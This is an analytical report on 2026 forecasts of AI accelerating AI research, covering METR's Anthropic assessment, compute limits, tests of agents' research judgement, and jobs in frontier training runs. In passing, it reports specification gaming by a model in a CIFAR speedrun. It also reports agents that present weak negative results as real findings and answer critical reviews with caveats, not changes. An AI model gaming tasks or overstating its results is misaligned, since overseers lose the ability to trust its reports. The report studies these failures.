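Filtering is a standard way to update a forecast, but here it leaves only the model's extreme runs. Even Kokotajlo's August version put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. When nearly all of a model's runs fall short, the model may be wrong in a way that filtering can't fix. For example, if ordinary coding help speeds up research more than the model allows, Anthropic could have reached 1.7 with AI whose research taste was still poor. The speed-up in the filtered runs would then come from better research taste than the AI actually had, and their forecast date would be too early.

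There are good reasons to suspect this kind of error. When the AI Futures Project built the model in December 2025, it deliberately reduced the speed-up that AI gives before full automation. Kokotajlo's inputs also started low. His August estimates imply a coding uplift of about 2.5x by mid-November. Even if that uplift applied to all research labour, Cotra's first two steps would give an overall pace only 1.4 times the old one, assuming algorithms supply two thirds of progress.

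Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the miss, including changes to the inputs and to the model, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. Others had also underestimated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The February date is therefore the weakest in the table, even though it comes from the most detailed model. The other five dates, from July 2027 to mid-2028, are more believable, but they aren't independent because most of the evidence comes from staff polls, Anthropic's index and the company's ratings of its own work, and the same forecasters chose how to extrapolate from it.

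The update also reversed the comparison with AI 2027. In August, the Project had judged that events were behind the scenario. A speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 would put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario. The two results are compatible because the August grade averaged many measures, including revenue and compute, while the new comparison uses only AI's effect on research, the measure that matters most for how soon research becomes automated.

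### One company's evidence

METR studied only Anthropic, and its estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, so it is risky to conclude that the whole industry has doubled its pace. The limitation matters less for the forecast dates, because a milestone counts as reached once one company reaches it. The forecast would fail only if Anthropic's acceleration were not real or soon stopped.

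The finding could be partly an illusion if models have improved mainly at the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which leave out much of the judgement in a training run, and said the connection to wider ability was uncertain. It also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the finding significant because AI appears to be helping people build better AI faster. That is reasonable, since fast coding and quick experiments help a company whether or not its models have good judgement. But the finding supports forecast dates for automated coding better than those for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

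A year of results is also a short series, and the earlier period may be a poor baseline. It begins in March 2024, before the first reasoning models and the faster progress that Epoch AI linked to them, so the shift to reasoning models may explain some of the difference between the two periods. This is consistent with METR's view that other factors played a large role in late 2025. The shift happened too early to explain why progress was still fast in October 2026, but METR's reasons for crediting AI with the current pace are mostly redacted.

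#### What the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say where the redactions affected its conclusions, but could not publish several key measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

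Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR did say that its judgement rested on more than the benchmarks. But it also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous, so seeing all the evidence would not necessarily make the answer clear.

METR disclosed other limits on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement to an unusual degree, and a forecast that relies mainly on this assessment depends on the same trust. The finding deserves substantial weight because METR had no stake in a high number and its researchers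 had not expected one, but the 80% figure is a guess that outsiders cannot check.

### Whether compute will hold research back

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster researchers will soon be waiting for chips. An engineer can write the code for an experiment in hours instead of days, but testing the idea still takes cluster time, electricity and clean data, so once chips are short, faster coding only adds to the queue of experiments waiting to run.

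METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) adds that more labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research, while compute growth has not sped up. If experiments were a hard limit, the extra labour should have made little difference. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck objection, but not a limit that appears later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and researchers could not discover those without larger training runs.

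Davidson's reply holds only if experimental compute has grown no faster than before, which Tadepalli (2026) questions in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a sensible company will give them more chips for the tests. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which research speed is labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labour and the company multiplies experimental compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up. Applying that share to METR's 80% makes AI directly responsible for 44% of the acceleration.

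METR is confident that training compute was not the cause, but that doesn't rule this out, because experiments use a separate part of Anthropic's computing power. The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic could expand that part so quickly, since it would have had to buy more chips in a tight market or take them from customers and large training runs. It probably did expand it somewhat, which would put AI's direct share between 44% and 80%.

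The objection has a larger effect on Cotra's calculation. Cotra squared the speed-up because labour had to make up for experimental compute growing only at its old rate. If compute rose as much as labour, speeding up algorithmic progress 2.5 to 3 times would take a labour uplift of only 2.5x to 3x, instead of 6x to 9x, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's AI would then be much further from replacing its researchers than it would be with a 10x uplift. Further acceleration would need both more chips and better models.

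Davidson still thinks the case for earlier full automation is strong, because AI is better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He is less sure that progress would keep accelerating afterwards, and less confident of this than the AI Futures Project seems to be. The timing of full automation matters more for forecasting autonomous frontier training, because agents could do all the work of a training run without making progress keep accelerating.

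## What tests of research judgement show, July–November 2026

The November forecasts depend heavily on how good AI already is at research judgement, and the published part of METR's assessment of Anthropic contains little evidence about that. Between July and November 2026, several groups tested research judgement more directly. They gave agents research problems with no simple score to improve, or asked models to judge ideas, and compared the results with what experts had done or thought. Agents could usually do the engineering, but they were much worse at choosing what to try and at noticing when their work wasn't good enough.

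### METR's longer tasks

METR's old suite couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. On November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's trend with a second suite, which has much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

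This is close to the old suite's trend. If the figure is METR's usual 50% horizon and a working week is 40 hours, it can be compared with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February. Doubling every 131 days from there gives about 39 hours in mid September and 55 at the time of the update. A working month is two doublings longer than a week, so agents would reach it a little over seven months later, around mid 2027. Nguyen and Fithian had seen no reason to assume the trend would stay straight beyond 30-hour tasks. So far it apparently has, though the lengths of the new tasks are partly estimates, and errors in those estimates could hide a change in the trend.

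METR also included tasks that require judgement, including one in which models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR calls the work of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The article also reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which is hard to reconcile with a rating above the bar. By METR's own wording, which is the better guide, the best designs are at about the minimum standard.

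In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar dataset of conceptual arguments in September to test Opus 5.5 before its release. Rating arguments is relevant to training models because both require telling a good reason from a bad one when no test can settle it.

The weaker results are unsurprising, because models are harder to train on work where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction.

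The two ratings suggest that evaluation design is improving, but they don't give a growth rate. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Forecasters can't extrapolate from a rating like "borderline above the bar" the way they can from a trend measured in hours.

### Contests in training small models

Agents have had more success on research problems with quick feedback. In a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, Claude Fable 5 improved on the best known solution, according to the LessWrong post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve on that solution. They started from an older one and made mostly marginal changes, such as cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Each solution takes so little compute to run that the testers ran each one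 200 times to get an accurate score, so trying a bad idea wastes very little.

The AI company Prime Intellect also had agents compete to train small models quickly. It found that the models running the agents differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning changes all resembled published ones. Known methods may be enough for many frontier runs if Clark is right that the field mostly advances by scaling up what works and fixing what breaks. But an agent still has to choose among those methods without trying each one at full size.

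### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't already know the answers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, further credit for GPUs, and access to the web. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

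| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for data in tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both were clear rejections, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6. A borderline rejection from NeurIPS might not mean much, because its reviewers often disagree. Experiments in which two committees reviewed the same papers suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review.

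The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they first proposed closely resembled the original authors' directions. Their judgement failed after that. They tested their ideas on small datasets, picked by hand or generated, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

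The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts. In dozens of rounds, these systems never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing as before. They also ignored the length limit, so the conference would have rejected the papers on technical grounds.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. Nearly all the same failures appeared, so the original scaffold was probably not the main cause. Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but that bias can't explain the unspent budget or the ambitions dropped on the first day.

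An agent with these habits would be dangerous in charge of a frontier run. An agent that responds to a bad review by adding a caveat might also note an odd loss curve in the log and let the run continue.

Agents also struggle to find questions worth asking. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five complete papers with no research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty, and acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below main-conference standard. Nobody had calibrated those reviewers against human decisions, so even the workshop rating is uncertain.

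### Real work at OpenAI and Epoch AI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post, reports figures on the tasks the company's researchers give to agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

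In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". An earlier post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both posts can be right if agents succeed at some tasks that take several days but fail at many that take an afternoon, in which case task length is a poor guide to which jobs a company can hand over.

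*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on task length greatly overstate what AI can do. Naam used ECI scores to estimate a METR 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compared the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied.

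These ratios probably exaggerate the gap, because METR measures how long tasks take newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on METR's code. If OpenAI's task lengths are the times its own researchers would need, this difference alone could reduce a ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7.

Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. Such tasks could greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon. If nobody could do 15% of the tasks, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β at 1 in METR's formula, the measured horizon would be a quarter as long as if every task were possible. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

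The gap is smaller at 50% success. A curve that passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at three hours gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's figure of a working week is about 18 times as long, and the advantage of knowing the system could explain much or even all of that difference.

Slow growth in the internal figures is also hard to interpret. Researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, so a success rate can stay flat while the agents get better. OpenAI's September post describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks. Naam had hardly any data from Anthropic, the company whose progress matters most for the November forecasts, and criticised it for publishing so little.

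Even so, Naam's argument about reliability applies strongly to frontier training, where agents have to succeed far more often than 80% of the time.

In November, Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores. Several of the November forecasts extrapolate from that index or Anthropic's version of it, so it is worrying that the top-scoring models can't yet do employee-level work at a research institute. However, a pass-or-fail standard doesn't show how far the models fell short.

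### Whether judgement has its own trend

These results could mean that judgement is a separate skill that task-length trends don't measure. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents can't choose good hypotheses, or recognise that an approach has failed, by making small changes and watching a score. If they are right, forecasts that rely on task length give dates that are too early for any milestone that needs research judgement.

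This objection is strongest against simple extrapolations of METR's trend. The AI Futures Model already treats taste as a separate skill, so its dates are too early only if its estimates of AI taste are too high, which they may be. In the runs behind its February 2027 date, the AI typically had the taste of a median researcher at an AI company by September 2026. The agents in the NeurIPS test seem well below that level, though they used older models than those Anthropic has internally.

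The opposing view is that judgement is improving on its own trend. METR's ratings for evaluation design support this, as does an Anthropic measurement described in the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*. It compared the next step an AI proposed in real research sessions with the human researcher's. Claude Opus 4.7's step was better in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60%. However, choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a good project, because the researcher has already set the direction.

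P-Zero Research found that Claude Opus 5 matched experts on taste tasks with checkable answers. This is evidence that taste is within reach of current models. But companies can train models on tasks with checkable answers, so AI should catch up with experts on these taste tasks before others.

Models do worse when the only standard is expert opinion. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, a model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with those preferences about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models tested, with 60% at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

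The benchmark also shows how hard taste is to measure. Before the experts discussed their scores, their preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time. *TastyBench*, an earlier test, avoided expert opinion by asking models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. Frontier models were bad at this, but the test's creators suspected that citations were a poor measure of taste.

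Much of the disagreement is about whether skill at taste tasks that can be checked carries over to those that can't. The LessWrong post *TASTE*, which introduced Anthropic's benchmark, casts doubt on this. It argues that if gains on one hard-to-verify test transferred very well to others, models would probably already be much stronger in general. But it predicts that taste will generalise better in future.

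On balance, agents' research judgement seems to be improving, but from a lower level than their engineering skill, and there are too few measurements to estimate how fast. The results are consistent with a gap of either a few months or several years between automated coding and expert research taste. The forecasts for 2027 depend on the shorter gap, and the results give no good reason to assume it.

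### The jobs without a test

A wrong choice costs far more in a frontier run than in any of these tests. A cluster of 200,000 chips uses about 100 million chip-hours in three weeks. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, an agent that let a bad run continue that long would waste about $200 million. A company can't afford many such mistakes, so agents would have little chance to learn from them.

Agents have already done one of the jobs in training a real product. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from fairly vague instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page system card, the document describing its tests and risks, doesn't mention this work. Post-training gives results within days, so it should be one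 of the first jobs agents succeed at.

The table lists the published test or demonstration that comes closest to each job requiring judgement.

| Job | Closest evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the data mix | PostTrainBench | Pre-training data for a large model |
| Choosing small-scale experiments | Prime Intellect's tests with small models | Whether the result holds at full size |
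| Launching on tens of thousands of chips | None | The whole job |
| Diagnosing faults and loss spikes | OpenAI's training-run checks | Deciding whether to stop or restart |
| Post-training | GPT-5.6 Sol's work on Luna | A frontier model |
| Deciding what to change next | Kirgis and colleagues' two questions | Choices that commit months of computing |

OpenAI's 79% on training-run checks is the most relevant figure, but it is too low for unsupervised work. If each check were independent, an agent would get ten in a row right only 9% of the time. Some wrong answers would be harmless false alarms, but others could let a fault damage the model for days.

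People at OpenAI still judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or pause. At Anthropic, people make a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, according to the company's account in The Decoder. That percentage counts a minor choice of settings the same as stopping a run, so people could make very few of the decisions and still make all the most important ones.

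No published test covers the decision to stop or continue a full-scale run, though companies could build one cheaply from their records of past runs. They could show an agent the loss curve, hardware logs and test scores up to a certain day, and ask whether it would continue, go back to an earlier checkpoint or start again. They could then compare its answers with what their staff decided and what happened afterwards.
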